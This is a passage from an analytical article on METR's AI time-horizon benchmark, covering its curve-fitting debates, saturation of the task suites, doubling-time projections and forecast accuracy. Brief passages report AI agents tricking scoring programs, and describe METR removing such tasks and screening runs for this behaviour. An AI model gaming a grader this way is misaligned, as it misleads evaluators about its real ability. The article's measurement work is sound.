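Kwa replied in the comments that METR's method is closer to the marginal horizon. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, including the unusually hard ones. Suppose an agent succeeds 95 percent of the time at half of the one-hour tasks and 35 percent of the time at the other half. METR's curve has to match the overall rate of 65 percent, and METR never calculates the difficulty of an average one-hour task. The wide variation in difficulty therefore already flattens the curve.

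Barry made the same point and agreed with Moss that the marginal horizon is the right one. Moss accepted that it had been wrong to describe METR's method as measuring the typical horizon. But Moss was not convinced that it measured the marginal horizon either, and suggested that it might measure something else.

Like Moss, Barry had also built a model that explicitly accounts for differences in difficulty. It gave recent leading AI models marginal 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's, whereas Moss had found much shorter ones. Part of the increase may come from how Barry selected the data, since the 50 percent horizons were often somewhat longer too. Barry guessed that Moss's model gave shorter horizons because it included tasks whose lengths METR had only estimated. An error in the estimated length makes a task look unusually hard or easy for its length, so these tasks make difficulty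 seem to vary more than it does.

Barry's work supports Moss on the definition, but not on the claim that METR's 80 percent horizons are ten times too long. Barry's model and most of the alternative curves suggest they are too short. An 80 percent horizon of 0.8 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also hard to reconcile with METR's finding that models from that time almost always succeeded at tasks of under four minutes. That comparison is not decisive, because most of those tasks were SWAA tasks of 30 seconds or less.

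### Ord's constant failure rate

Ord proposed a simpler curve in 2025. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of a task, where the task's length is the time it takes a human. The agent's success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and its 50 percent horizon is its half-life. An agent with a one-hour half-life would succeed at half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

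Ord's explanation was that a long task consists of many steps, and that failing at any one of them ruins the whole attempt. An agent with a 50 percent chance of getting through each day's work would then have only a 25 percent chance of completing a two-day task.

Ord's model describes each agent with one number, the half-life, which determines all the other horizons. The 80 percent horizon is always 0.322 times the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon is about a seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 80 percent horizon was about a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons are generally four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons, so Ord's model tends to make agents look more reliable on short tasks than they are. It would give GPT-5 an 80 percent horizon of 44 minutes,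 while METR's estimate was 25 minutes.

The model fit people even less well. METR's baseliners succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they should have succeeded less than 1 percent of the time at 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20 percent of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes. He also pointed out that combining results from people of different ability would produce the same pattern, even if each person had a constant failure rate.

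In February 2026, Ord dropped his assumption of a constant failure rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with Weibull curves, which allow the failure rate to rise or fall as a task goes on. The rate appeared to fall for every model, and faster for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this result and concluded that agents do better than he had thought on tasks longer than their 50 percent horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

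Hamilton's Weibull curve fit the data almost as well as METR's curve, and Barry's tests also found little difference between the two. But Ord notes that the Weibull curve can give a 99 percent horizon 20 times shorter than METR's curve does. Starting from the same 50 percent horizon for GPT-5, the Weibull curve would give a 99 percent horizon of about two seconds, METR's formula 42 seconds, and Ord's original model two minutes. Ord now calls 99 percent horizons "deeply uncertain", which further supports METR's decision not to publish them.

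The fitted curves can't show whether an agent really becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task, because METR's horizon data record whether each attempt succeeded, not when it went wrong. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 1,000 minutes on the other half. Its success rate is about 75 percent on 10-minute tasks, 52 percent on 40-minute tasks and 47 percent on 80-minute tasks. The decline slows because the agent already fails at nearly all the 40-minute tasks with the shorter half-life, even though its failure rate stays constant within each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

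Zhao proved that a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can produce exactly the same curve as METR's whenever the slope is 1 or less, that is, when the 80 percent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. Tasks on which the failure rate rises as the agent works can also produce that curve. The curves that led Ord to abandon his model therefore don't show that it was wrong about individual tasks.

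Zhao proposes looking at repeated attempts at the same task instead. If the failure rate is constant, completing a one-hour task twice in a row is as likely as completing a two-hour task once. If the rate falls during a task, the agent is less likely to fail in the second hour of a two-hour task than in the first, so a single task would have to be longer than two hours to be as difficult as completing a one-hour task twice. If the rate rises, a task shorter than two hours would be as difficult.

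In the TH1 data, results for all five frontier models pointed to a failure rate that rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's conclusion. In TH1.1, the answer depended on whether the human times came from baselines or estimates. Zhao does not claim to have settled the matter. Repeated attempts at a task would also have the same outcome more often if human time were a poor guide to how difficult the task is for AI. The test assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour, and METR's data can't show whether that is true. To find out, researchers would have to test agents on versions of the same task that differ only in length.

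## Are there enough long tasks to measure the newest models?

METR learns the most about an agent from tasks close in length to its time horizon. An agent with a horizon of several hours completes nearly every five-minute task, so more five-minute tasks would hardly change the estimate of its horizon. For most of 2025, the longest measured horizon was between one and four hours, but METR's first suite had only 14 tasks of that length.

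A pseudonymous critic argued in December 2025 that 14 tasks could not support the conclusions people were drawing from the chart about AI timelines and the race between the United States and China. Under METR's formula, with a slope of 0.87, an agent with a one-hour horizon should complete about five out of 14 two-hour tasks, and an agent with a two-hour horizon about seven. Doubling the horizon in this range therefore adds only about two successes. METR fits its curve to tasks of every length, which makes the estimate steadier than this example suggests, but a few odd results can still change it a lot.

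Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, succeeded at about 60 percent of the tasks that take a person one to two hours. METR still gave it a horizon of just under an hour, because it failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the curve down. There were only six of those longer tasks, and most were cybersecurity contests. The critic suspected that Anthropic had avoided training the model in cybersecurity because the same skills help attackers. If so, a decision about one field shortened a horizon that many people take as a measure of general ability.

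### Training for the chart

The critic also worried that developers could lengthen their models' horizons without making them better at long work in general. METR keeps most of its tasks private, but it has published a short description and the length of each HCAST task. Most of the tasks in the important range were about cybersecurity or machine learning. If a developer wrote practice problems on these topics, or bought them from a data company, its models' horizons would probably rise, even if the developer wasn't thinking about METR's chart. OpenAI, for example, has said openly that it trains its Codex models for these skills, which its customers want anyway.

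A model that has practised on many cybersecurity problems really is better at cybersecurity, so this is not cheating in the usual sense. But the practice makes the model's results on METR's tasks a worse guide to how well it does other work, and keeping the solutions private doesn't prevent that.

The critic also reproduced METR's exponential trend using only the overall percentage of tasks each model solved and the same slope for every model, without knowing which tasks the models got right. For a fixed suite, a time horizon therefore contains much the same information as a percentage score, converted into human time. The critic suggested that METR's choice of curve almost guarantees a steady exponential trend, but this doesn't follow. A METR researcher replied that many other curves fit the data reasonably well and give the same trend. Nguyen and Fithian also point out that the fitting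 doesn't use the models' release dates. The curve converts a model's results into hours, but it doesn't affect how soon a developer releases a model that can achieve those results.

### Why METR doesn't just add long tasks

Other critics asked why METR, which has plenty of money, had not added more long tasks. Kwa replied that designing many new tasks is hard, especially when people have to be timed doing them. METR had spent several researcher-years on the human baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench, and the set was still incomplete. He expects the difficulty to grow exponentially as tasks get longer.

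Kwa also expects longer tasks to be less valid, partly because most work that takes a person 16 hours or more is not fully self-contained. An engineer on a two-week project normally asks colleagues for information and may learn halfway through that the goal has changed. To turn the project into a test, METR would have to remove much of what makes it typical.

Lee (2026) calculates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, because many would have to quit their jobs to take part. Cost is a problem for other benchmarks too. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on LessWrong, many academics were shocked in 2024 that the science benchmark GPQA had cost $100,000, and benchmarks that can challenge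 the best models have kept getting more expensive since.

A second METR employee agreed that the shortage of long tasks was a problem and described an attempt to fix it. METR had worked with Epoch AI on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an agent rebuilds an existing program. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of 16,000 lines, a job it believed would take an engineer weeks. But the tasks resembled those in METR's suite less than METR had wanted, and models had partly saturated the benchmark before it was finished.

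MirrorCode shows that length alone doesn't make a task useful for extending the suite. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's own tasks, yet it could do weeks of the kind of work MirrorCode tests, perhaps because the original program gives the agent an exact target. The model's horizon would have been far longer if METR had filled the upper end of its suite with such tasks, and might have been shorter with tasks that suited the model less.

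Kwa accepts that the time horizon will eventually not be worth maintaining in its original form. METR is looking into cheaper methods, such as having AI judges estimate how long tasks take, or using data from people's ordinary work. Many of these would not give a result in human hours. Kwa thinks it plausible that by 2027 METR will be able to tell whether AI makes people ten times as productive, but not whether an AI's time horizon is longer than 200 hours.

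### What changed in TH1.1

METR had already enlarged its suite in January 2026. For TH1.1, it added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228. All the new tasks came from HCAST and had passed METR's quality checks too late for the original paper. METR also revised 53 existing tasks, changing the human time for 26 of them. It generally revised or removed tasks because they had confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or a scoring program that agents could easily trick. The new suite has 157 tasks from HCAST, five from RE-Bench and the same 66 from SWAA.

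The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 in the first suite to 31 in the new one. METR had measured human times for six of the 14 but only five of the 31, and estimated the rest. It now had more long tasks to test the best models on, but was less sure how long those tasks take.

METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. It left out the others because they were no longer available, needed major changes to the scaffold or had been far from the frontier when they came out. The table shows seven of the 14.

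| Model | TH1 horizon (minutes) | TH1.1 horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The estimates for the two oldest models in the table fell and those for the newer ones rose, so progress since 2023 looks faster in TH1.1. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It considers the new suite better overall and thinks the improvement justifies the change in what the suite measures.

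METR adds that the new estimates are generally within the old confidence intervals. One exception is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose new horizon of 3.6 minutes is just below its old interval of 4 to 16.1 minutes. Staying inside the intervals is a weak test, because they allow for the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, while 155 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 came from the first suite. Replacing or adding about a third of the tasks and revising some of the rest raised GPT-5's horizon by more than half.

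The additional long tasks made the horizon estimates for the strongest models more precise. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1 hour and 50 minutes to about 21 hours before the change, and 2 hours and 50 minutes to about 12 hours in TH1.1. Its upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, but METR still considered the interval very wide.

### New tasks or new testing software?

METR also switched its testing software at the same time, from Vivaria, which it had built, to Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute. A change in a model's horizon could therefore have come from either the tasks or the software. To separate the two effects, METR tested five models on the old tasks with both programs, and three models on the new tasks with both.

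The new tasks account for nearly all of the increase in o3's horizon. They raised it from 94 to 116 minutes with Vivaria, and switching to Inspect then raised it to 119. For Claude Opus 4.5, switching to Inspect lowered the horizon on the old tasks from 289 to 270 minutes, and the new tasks then raised it to 320.

On the old tasks, the software sometimes seemed to matter more. With Inspect, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. When METR compared the models' scores task by task, only GPT-4o and o3 had a statistically significant difference, and both did slightly better with Vivaria. Sonnet 4.5's horizon therefore rose by about a third without a statistically significant change in its scores, so the increase could be chance. METR concludes that the new tasks and random variation between runs explain most of the changes in TH1.1,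 and its figures support this.

Some critics also suspected that METR held models back by testing them in its own scaffolds instead of Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models. METR had tried both tools and found no significant difference.

### Public and private tasks

Witkin suspected that models had memorised some of METR's solutions, but he did not compare the models' results on public and private tasks. Barry made that comparison in METR's March 2026 analysis. Instructions and solutions were publicly available for 34 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1: one from SWAA, 28 from HCAST and all five from RE-Bench. The public versions come with a request not to train on them.

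Leaving out these 34 tasks usually raised or lowered a model's 50 percent horizon by only 5 to 10 percent, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40 percent, from 11 hours and 59 minutes to 7 hours and 11 minutes. The 80 percent horizons generally changed more, and many recent models did somewhat worse on the private tasks alone.

RE-Bench caused almost all of the drop for Opus 4.6. On the problem with scrambled embeddings, the success rate rose from 50 percent for Opus 4.5 to 100 percent for Opus 4.6. On another, which involves training a small chat model with reinforcement learning, it rose from zero to 100 percent. Opus 4.6 also made large gains on two of the other three. METR rates every RE-Bench problem at eight hours, so these few successes were at the lengths where METR had the least data.

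METR asked Anthropic about this, and Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Barry thinks the high scores are legitimate. In most RE-Bench problems, the agent has to improve a measurable result as much as it can, and Opus 4.6 also did unusually well on other problems of this kind in Anthropic's own tests. Barry suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon.

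Outsiders can't verify Anthropic's statement, and the public HCAST tasks don't help, because Opus 4.5 succeeded every time at 26 of the 28. But Barry's explanation is plausible, and the other models' results make it unlikely that memorised solutions have generally lengthened 50 percent horizons much. The comparison can't detect the subtler problem of developers training models on the topics the tasks cover, because METR has described the private HCAST tasks as well as the public ones.

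METR uses language models, keywords and manual checks to search its records for runs in which an agent tricked the scoring program. Several people review the suspicious runs before METR settles their scores. METR also checks whether agents ran out of tokens, the units of text they process, so that it doesn't mistake a tight limit for a lack of ability.

### Saturation in 2026

The improvement from TH1.1 didn't last long. METR released the new suite on 29 January 2026 and added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February. The interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its upper limit was about 5.5 times the estimate, a higher ratio than for Opus 4.5 on the old suite. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

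Saturation looks different on METR's chart than on an ordinary benchmark. Lee compares the chart with MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which the leading models have all scored between 88 and 93 percent since 2024. About 6.5 percent of MMLU's questions contain errors, so the scores bunch together with little room to rise. METR's scale, by contrast, has no maximum. When a model starts to solve the hardest tasks, METR has fewer failures to show where the model's ability ends, and the upper limit of the interval rises sharply. The 66-hour limit for Opus 4.6 is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite, so it depends on extending the fitted curve well beyond the task lengths METR had tested.

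Agents with very different long horizons may differ on only a few tasks. As a rough calculation, if all 31 of the long tasks in TH1.1 took 12 hours and the slope were 0.87, METR would expect an agent with a 16-hour horizon to complete about 17 of them and one with a 32-hour horizon about 22. That is a difference of five tasks, and fewer independent results if some of the five belonged to the same family. Rein wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The 14.5-hour estimate predates METR's correction of the regularization mistake.

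Critics complained that readers could not see this because METR had cut off the chart below the top of the interval for Opus 4.6. The METR employee who had described MirrorCode agreed that METR should present the uncertainty better, and wrote that the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was beyond what TH1.1 could measure accurately. The employee still defended the comparisons between models as generally significant. Cotra was more cautious about the newest models, and wrote in March that it had become very hard to tell different levels of ability apart in this range.

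On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and put a notice on the results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. The timing suggests that Mythos Preview had reached or passed that limit. The limit is only a little over half the length of the longest tasks, which makes sense because METR needs a fair number of tasks well above an agent's horizon to find where the agent begins to fail.

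Mythos Preview was the last model on the chart that Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed in October. After adding it, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a horizon. METR says it publishes a horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. But it also has limited capacity and skips some releases, so saturation may not explain every missing horizon. METR's best-known chart provided little information about the frontier for about half of 2026.

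### The longer tasks in TH2

METR responded to saturation in November with a new suite. According to Newsroom America, it adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and the more open-ended judgment tasks. On tasks whose results a program can check, METR found that AI's abilities were still improving exponentially. This is important evidence against the idea that the trend only appeared to continue because the old suite could no longer measure the best models.

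Kinniment and colleagues limited their report to public models. It includes a section of robustness checks and an appendix of diagnostics for the time horizons. A month earlier, Nguyen and Fithian had recommended reading time horizons alongside plots of how difficulty for AI changes with human time, particularly when a suite grows to include longer tasks. They had found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely changed, and there could be another somewhere beyond 30 hours, where the first suite had no tasks. If so, a small improvement in ability would look like a very large jump in time horizon.

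Joining a new suite to the old chart creates a similar problem. For the long-run trend in TH1.1, METR kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and used new ones for later models. That is reasonable only if tasks that take humans the same time are about equally hard for AI in both suites. TH1.1 consisted mostly of tasks from the first suite, yet some horizons changed by more than half. A suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks could change them even more. The best safeguard is to test the same models on both suites, preferably models with horizons of a few hours, which TH1.1 can still measure fairly well.

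Longer tasks also don't fix several of the old weaknesses. METR still has to estimate how long many of them take people, and automatically scored tasks still favour the skills that developers train most. The open-ended tasks avoid this second problem but are much harder to measure in hours.

A suite of longer tasks will eventually saturate too. Lee suggested in April that tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours would keep METR's measure useful for at least a couple more years. That may be optimistic, because TH1.1 became unreliable at a little over half the length of its longest task. At the same ratio, a suite with tasks of up to 160 hours would be reliable for horizons up to about 85 hours, which is less than three doublings above the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. If horizons double every four months, the best models would reach 85 hours within a year of that model's release.

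## Can the doubling time be projected forward?

To predict when AI agents will be able to do tasks that take humans a month, one has to choose a doubling time. METR has published several, and the shortest is less than half the longest.

| Version | Models released | Doubling time | 95 percent interval | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 162 to 223 days | 3.6-fold |
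| TH1 and TH1.1 joined | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | none given | 3.6-fold |
| TH1 | since 2023 | 165 days | 129 to 211 days | 4.6-fold |
| TH1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days | 6.9-fold |
| TH1 | since 2024 | 109 days | none given | 10-fold |
| TH1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | none given | 17-fold |
| TH2 | up to November 2026 | about 3.6 months | none given | 10-fold |

In January 2026, METR published every figure except the one for TH2, which comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. That article is about METR's November report and cites the news site The Information.

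The start date affects the doubling time more than the choice of tasks does. Within TH1, starting in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time by 44 percent. Switching from TH1 to TH1.1 cuts it by about a fifth, whether the trend starts in 2023 or 2024. METR described progress since 2023 as 20 percent more rapid under TH1.1. This slightly understates the change, because cutting the doubling time by about a fifth gives about 26 percent more doublings in a year. ErnestScribbler's allowances for uncertain human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent.

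The figures since 2024 are also the least reliable. TH1.1 includes only 11 models that set a record at release, and some of those came out before 2024. The January figures all predate METR's correction of the regularization mistake, which had made recent progress look slightly faster than it was.

### Why the new tasks changed only the recent trend

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out about 32 months apart. Under TH1, their horizons were 5.4 and 289 minutes, a 54-fold increase, or 5.7 doublings. TH1.1 lowered the first to 3.5 minutes and raised the second to 320, a 91-fold increase, or 6.5 doublings. If these two models alone set the trend, the doubling time would fall from about 172 days to 151.

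METR's trend line also includes the models between them, and some of those models' horizons changed more. The horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 shrank by more than half, while GPT-5's grew by more than half. These changes help explain why METR's own estimate of the doubling time fell further, from 165 days to 131.

The trend from 2019 stayed the same because most of it lies outside the part of the series that changed. The joined series keeps the old horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. GPT-2's horizon of two seconds is about 13 doublings below Opus 4.5's, whether the latter is 289 or 320 minutes. The lower GPT-4 estimates fall partway along the series and mostly bend it, and METR found that the joined points fit a straight line slightly less well than the old ones.

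The identical result is weaker support for the long-run trend than it looks. Both series share their three earliest points, which strongly influence a line that covers almost seven years. METR also fitted the two lines to different sets of later models, so their agreement to within a day is partly luck.

### From 12 hours to a month of work

The calculation behind a projection is simple:

days needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

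Kwa and colleagues chose a target of one month of work, or 167 hours. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The target is 13.9 times as long, which is 3.8 doublings. The table shows how long it would take to reach the target at three of METR's doubling times, starting from this estimate and from either end of its confidence interval.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Days to reach 167 hours | Approximate date |
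|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 196 days | 745 | early 2028 |
| 12 hours | 131 days | 498 | mid-2027 |
| 12 hours | 89 days | 338 | January 2027 |
| 5.3 hours | 131 days | 652 | late 2027 |
| 66 hours | 131 days | 175 | summer 2026 |

Over this distance, uncertainty about the best model's time horizon spreads the projected date over 477 days, slightly more than the 407 days from the choice of doubling time.

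The doubling time matters more for more distant targets. An error in the starting horizon shifts the date by the same number of doublings however far away the target is, but an error in the doubling time accumulates with every doubling. A horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, is 7.4 doublings from 12 hours. Getting there would take four years at 196 days per doubling and less than two years at 89. The uncertainty from the starting horizon would still be 477 days.

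Kwa and colleagues similarly argue that even if all their measurements were wrong by a factor of 10, the trend would still lead within a decade to agents that can do many software tasks that take humans days or weeks. A factor of 10 is about 3.3 doublings, which would take a little under two years at the paper's rate of one doubling every 207 days.

### Is the growth really exponential?

All of these calculations assume exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. METR's data make some alternatives very unlikely.

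If the horizon had grown by the same number of minutes each year, from GPT-2's two seconds to o3's 110 minutes, it would have gained about 18 minutes a year. GPT-4 would have had a horizon of about 73 minutes in March 2023, but METR estimates it was about five. Opus 4.5 would have had a horizon of about two hours at the end of 2025, less than half of what METR measured.

A hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a fixed date, fails in the opposite way. In the simplest version, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Such a curve through GPT-2 and o3 would give GPT-4 a horizon of about six seconds and reach infinity within a day of o3's release.

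The trend also shows no sign of levelling off. o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and Kinniment and colleagues still found exponential growth on checkable tasks in November 2026. Kwa and colleagues also tested whether the very short SWAA tasks had created the trend. When they excluded those tasks, the growth rate for 2023 to 2025 was about 20 percent higher than the rate for the whole period since 2019. They count this as agreement with the longer trend, though it was also an early hint that progress had sped up.

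It is harder to tell whether the doubling time is constant or slowly shrinking. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on METR's TH1.1 horizons and three other measures of AI ability. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, predicted the later ones, then added one more model and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their prediction error over the following six months.

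Two separate exponential trends, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, predicted METR's horizons better than a single constant doubling time did, and best overall. Reasoning models, which first appeared in late 2024, work through a problem at length before they answer. On METR's horizons and two of the other measures, they brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. But several curves with steadily accelerating growth also predicted the horizons well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise rate.

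The fourth measure, based on unusual machine learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on working that way. Epoch AI also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. Still, the result suggests the speed-up may be limited to the kinds of work that developers train for most.

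### Curves that match the past and disagree about the future

In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted four curves to the TH1.1 data: constant exponential growth, two forms of faster growth, and one that levels off. All four fitted equally well. Moss then projected when each would reach a horizon of 125 years. The 95 percent range was June 2031 to October 2033 with constant exponential growth, and July 2028 to March 2032 with a quadratic curve, on which growth keeps speeding up.

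A small calculation shows how this can happen. If the doubling time starts at 131 days, three doublings take 393 days on a steady trend and 355 days on an accelerating trend where each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. The 38-day difference is about half the time between the releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so nobody could reliably detect it on METR's chart. Ten doublings take 853 days on the accelerating trend and 1,310 days on the steady one, by which point the time horizon on the accelerating trend has reached infinity.

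In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa says there is a good argument that an AGI would have an infinite time horizon, because it could do any mental task a person can, however long. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if the argument is right, the horizon must at some point start growing faster than exponentially. The argument doesn't establish when this would happen or how sharply growth would accelerate.

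Kwa gives the example of a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. One setting controls how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last, and changing it alone can move the predicted arrival of the first AI that automates coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050. Kwa says there is little data on what the setting should be. In effect, METR accepts Moss's criticism for long-range forecasts, and its own projection of a one-month horizon was much less ambitious than a projection of a 125-year horizon.

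Moss's result is less of a problem for projections of a year or two, because the curves stay close together over that period. Moss's case for a curve that levels off has also weakened, because the data ended with GPT-5.2 and METR has found continued exponential growth in later models.

### Is every doubling the same amount of progress?

On METR's chart, a rise from three minutes to 30 takes up the same height as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two are equally large improvements. In their October 2026 analysis, an agent's chance of success depends on two things, its ability and the difficulty of the task:

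log odds of success = a − b × d

Here a is the agent's ability, d is the task's difficulty, and b is a slope that all agents share. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a curve for d that only has to rise or stay level as tasks get longer, whereas METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount to d. They also let individual tasks and task families be harder or easier than is typical for their length.

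The model also adjusts for repeated attempts at the same task, which add less information than independent attempts would. If the attempts were independent, all of an agent's attempts at a task should have the same outcome about 60 percent of the time. In METR's data, this happens 83 percent of the time.

On the fitted curve, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An agent with a 15-minute horizon was only slightly more likely than one with a 4-minute horizon to succeed at a task of any given length.

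The leading models crossed most of this range between 2023 and 2024, but this flat stretch probably explains little of the trend. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their estimates of ability and put them on METR's chart, the points were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR fits a straight relationship across the whole suite, so the flat stretch has little influence on its estimates. METR's published horizons are therefore close to a measure of general ability on its tasks, converted into minutes. Nguyen and Fithian think this measure may be valuable, but that people shouldn't call it a time horizon if the true relationship is not straight. They do not dispute the exponential growth.

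If all agents have a slope of 0.87, the doublings on METR's chart are equal in the limited sense that each one multiplies an agent's odds of success on any task by about 1.8.

Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that test results can rank people or models but can't measure how fast AI is improving. Comparing the sizes of two improvements requires a scale on which every unit means the same amount, as every degree Celsius means the same difference in temperature. If one student gets six out of ten on a mathematics test and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but nobody would say 50 percent better. Converting scores into odds of success doesn't help, because being good at answering the questions on a test is still different from being good at mathematics.

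If hours of human time were such a scale, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, from about five hours to 12, would be a bigger advance than all the AI progress before it, which few people would accept. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is a little over one doubling and looks ordinary. Lewis doesn't think there is evidence that either scale is the true one. Lewis sees the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen in a nearly straight line, and METR's exponential chart as essentially the same picture with different vertical axes.

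Lewis also objects to treating the two as independent evidence that progress sped up in 2024, as readers of Epoch AI's comparison of four measures might do. People design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so a change in how they design them could make several measures show faster progress at the same time. Lewis raises this as a possibility but does not show that it happened.

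This argument affects a projected date less than a claim about the size of an improvement. Predicting when the horizon will reach 167 hours requires only that the pattern continue, whether or not the last doubling is as big an advance as the first. But the pattern may not continue. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising evenly with the logarithm of time beyond the 30 hours that METR's first suite covered.

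### What would a horizon of several months mean?

Kwa points out that a trend can be projected to a three-year horizon without anyone having defined what that horizon means, and no choice of curve can solve this. METR's original tasks are all self-contained, but most work that takes people months involves other people. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone on a three-year project who gets the usual feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole project with no contact at all. METR had no tasks with repeated human interaction that would have determined which interpretation was right.

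Cotra has another reason to doubt that the concept works beyond a few weeks. An hour of debugging is hard to divide among several people, but a month of software work is easier, and companies nearly always split up projects that take years. Cotra suspects that many long projects are really collections of tasks that take a few weeks each.

If that were entirely true, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some agents would manage and divide up the work, others would do the parts, and good records would replace a shared understanding of the whole. The horizon would then grow without limit soon after it passed 80 hours. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project so cleanly might take someone two months. But it might work for a surprisingly large share of software projects. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed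 measuring difficulty by the time a large team would need instead of one person, so that a project that is merely big would count as short.

Once the time horizon exceeds a few weeks, whether it grows exponentially or faster depends partly on which long tasks METR chooses and whether people could have divided them up.

### How the forecasts have turned out

Kwa and colleagues projected in 2025 that AI would reach a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Kwa later gave 2030 as the central date. To check how sensitive that date was to its data and methods, METR had made 10,000 random changes to the data for each source of uncertainty and recalculated the date each time, according to *METR measuring AI ability to complete long tasks*. This check accounts for errors in measuring the past trend but not for a possible change in the trend itself, which Kwa and colleagues mentioned separately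 as a limitation.

The trend has since changed. According to Faisal, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of September 2026, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. Continuing the 2025 trend of one doubling every 207 days from either Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o3 would have given a horizon of roughly 7 to 10 hours by September 2026. If a work week is 40 hours, that projection was too low by a factor of four to six.

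A month of work, or 167 hours, is about two doublings longer than a week of work. Even if growth slowed immediately to the old rate of one doubling every 196 days, the horizon would reach 167 hours in the autumn of 2027, well before the earliest date in the original range. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would get there in the spring of 2027. Both dates assume that METR's old and new suites measure horizons on the same scale, which is uncertain.

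The February example can also be checked against GPT-6 Astra, which came out a little over seven months after Opus 4.6. From a 12-hour start, doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days give horizons of about 26, 39 and 68 hours by then. The 131-day trend, which is the TH1.1 figure since 2023, came closest. That is encouraging, but the starting estimate could have been wrong by a factor of two or more, so the close match is partly luck. The projection from a 66-hour start with a 131-day doubling time, which had the horizon reaching a month by the summer, looks clearly wrong.

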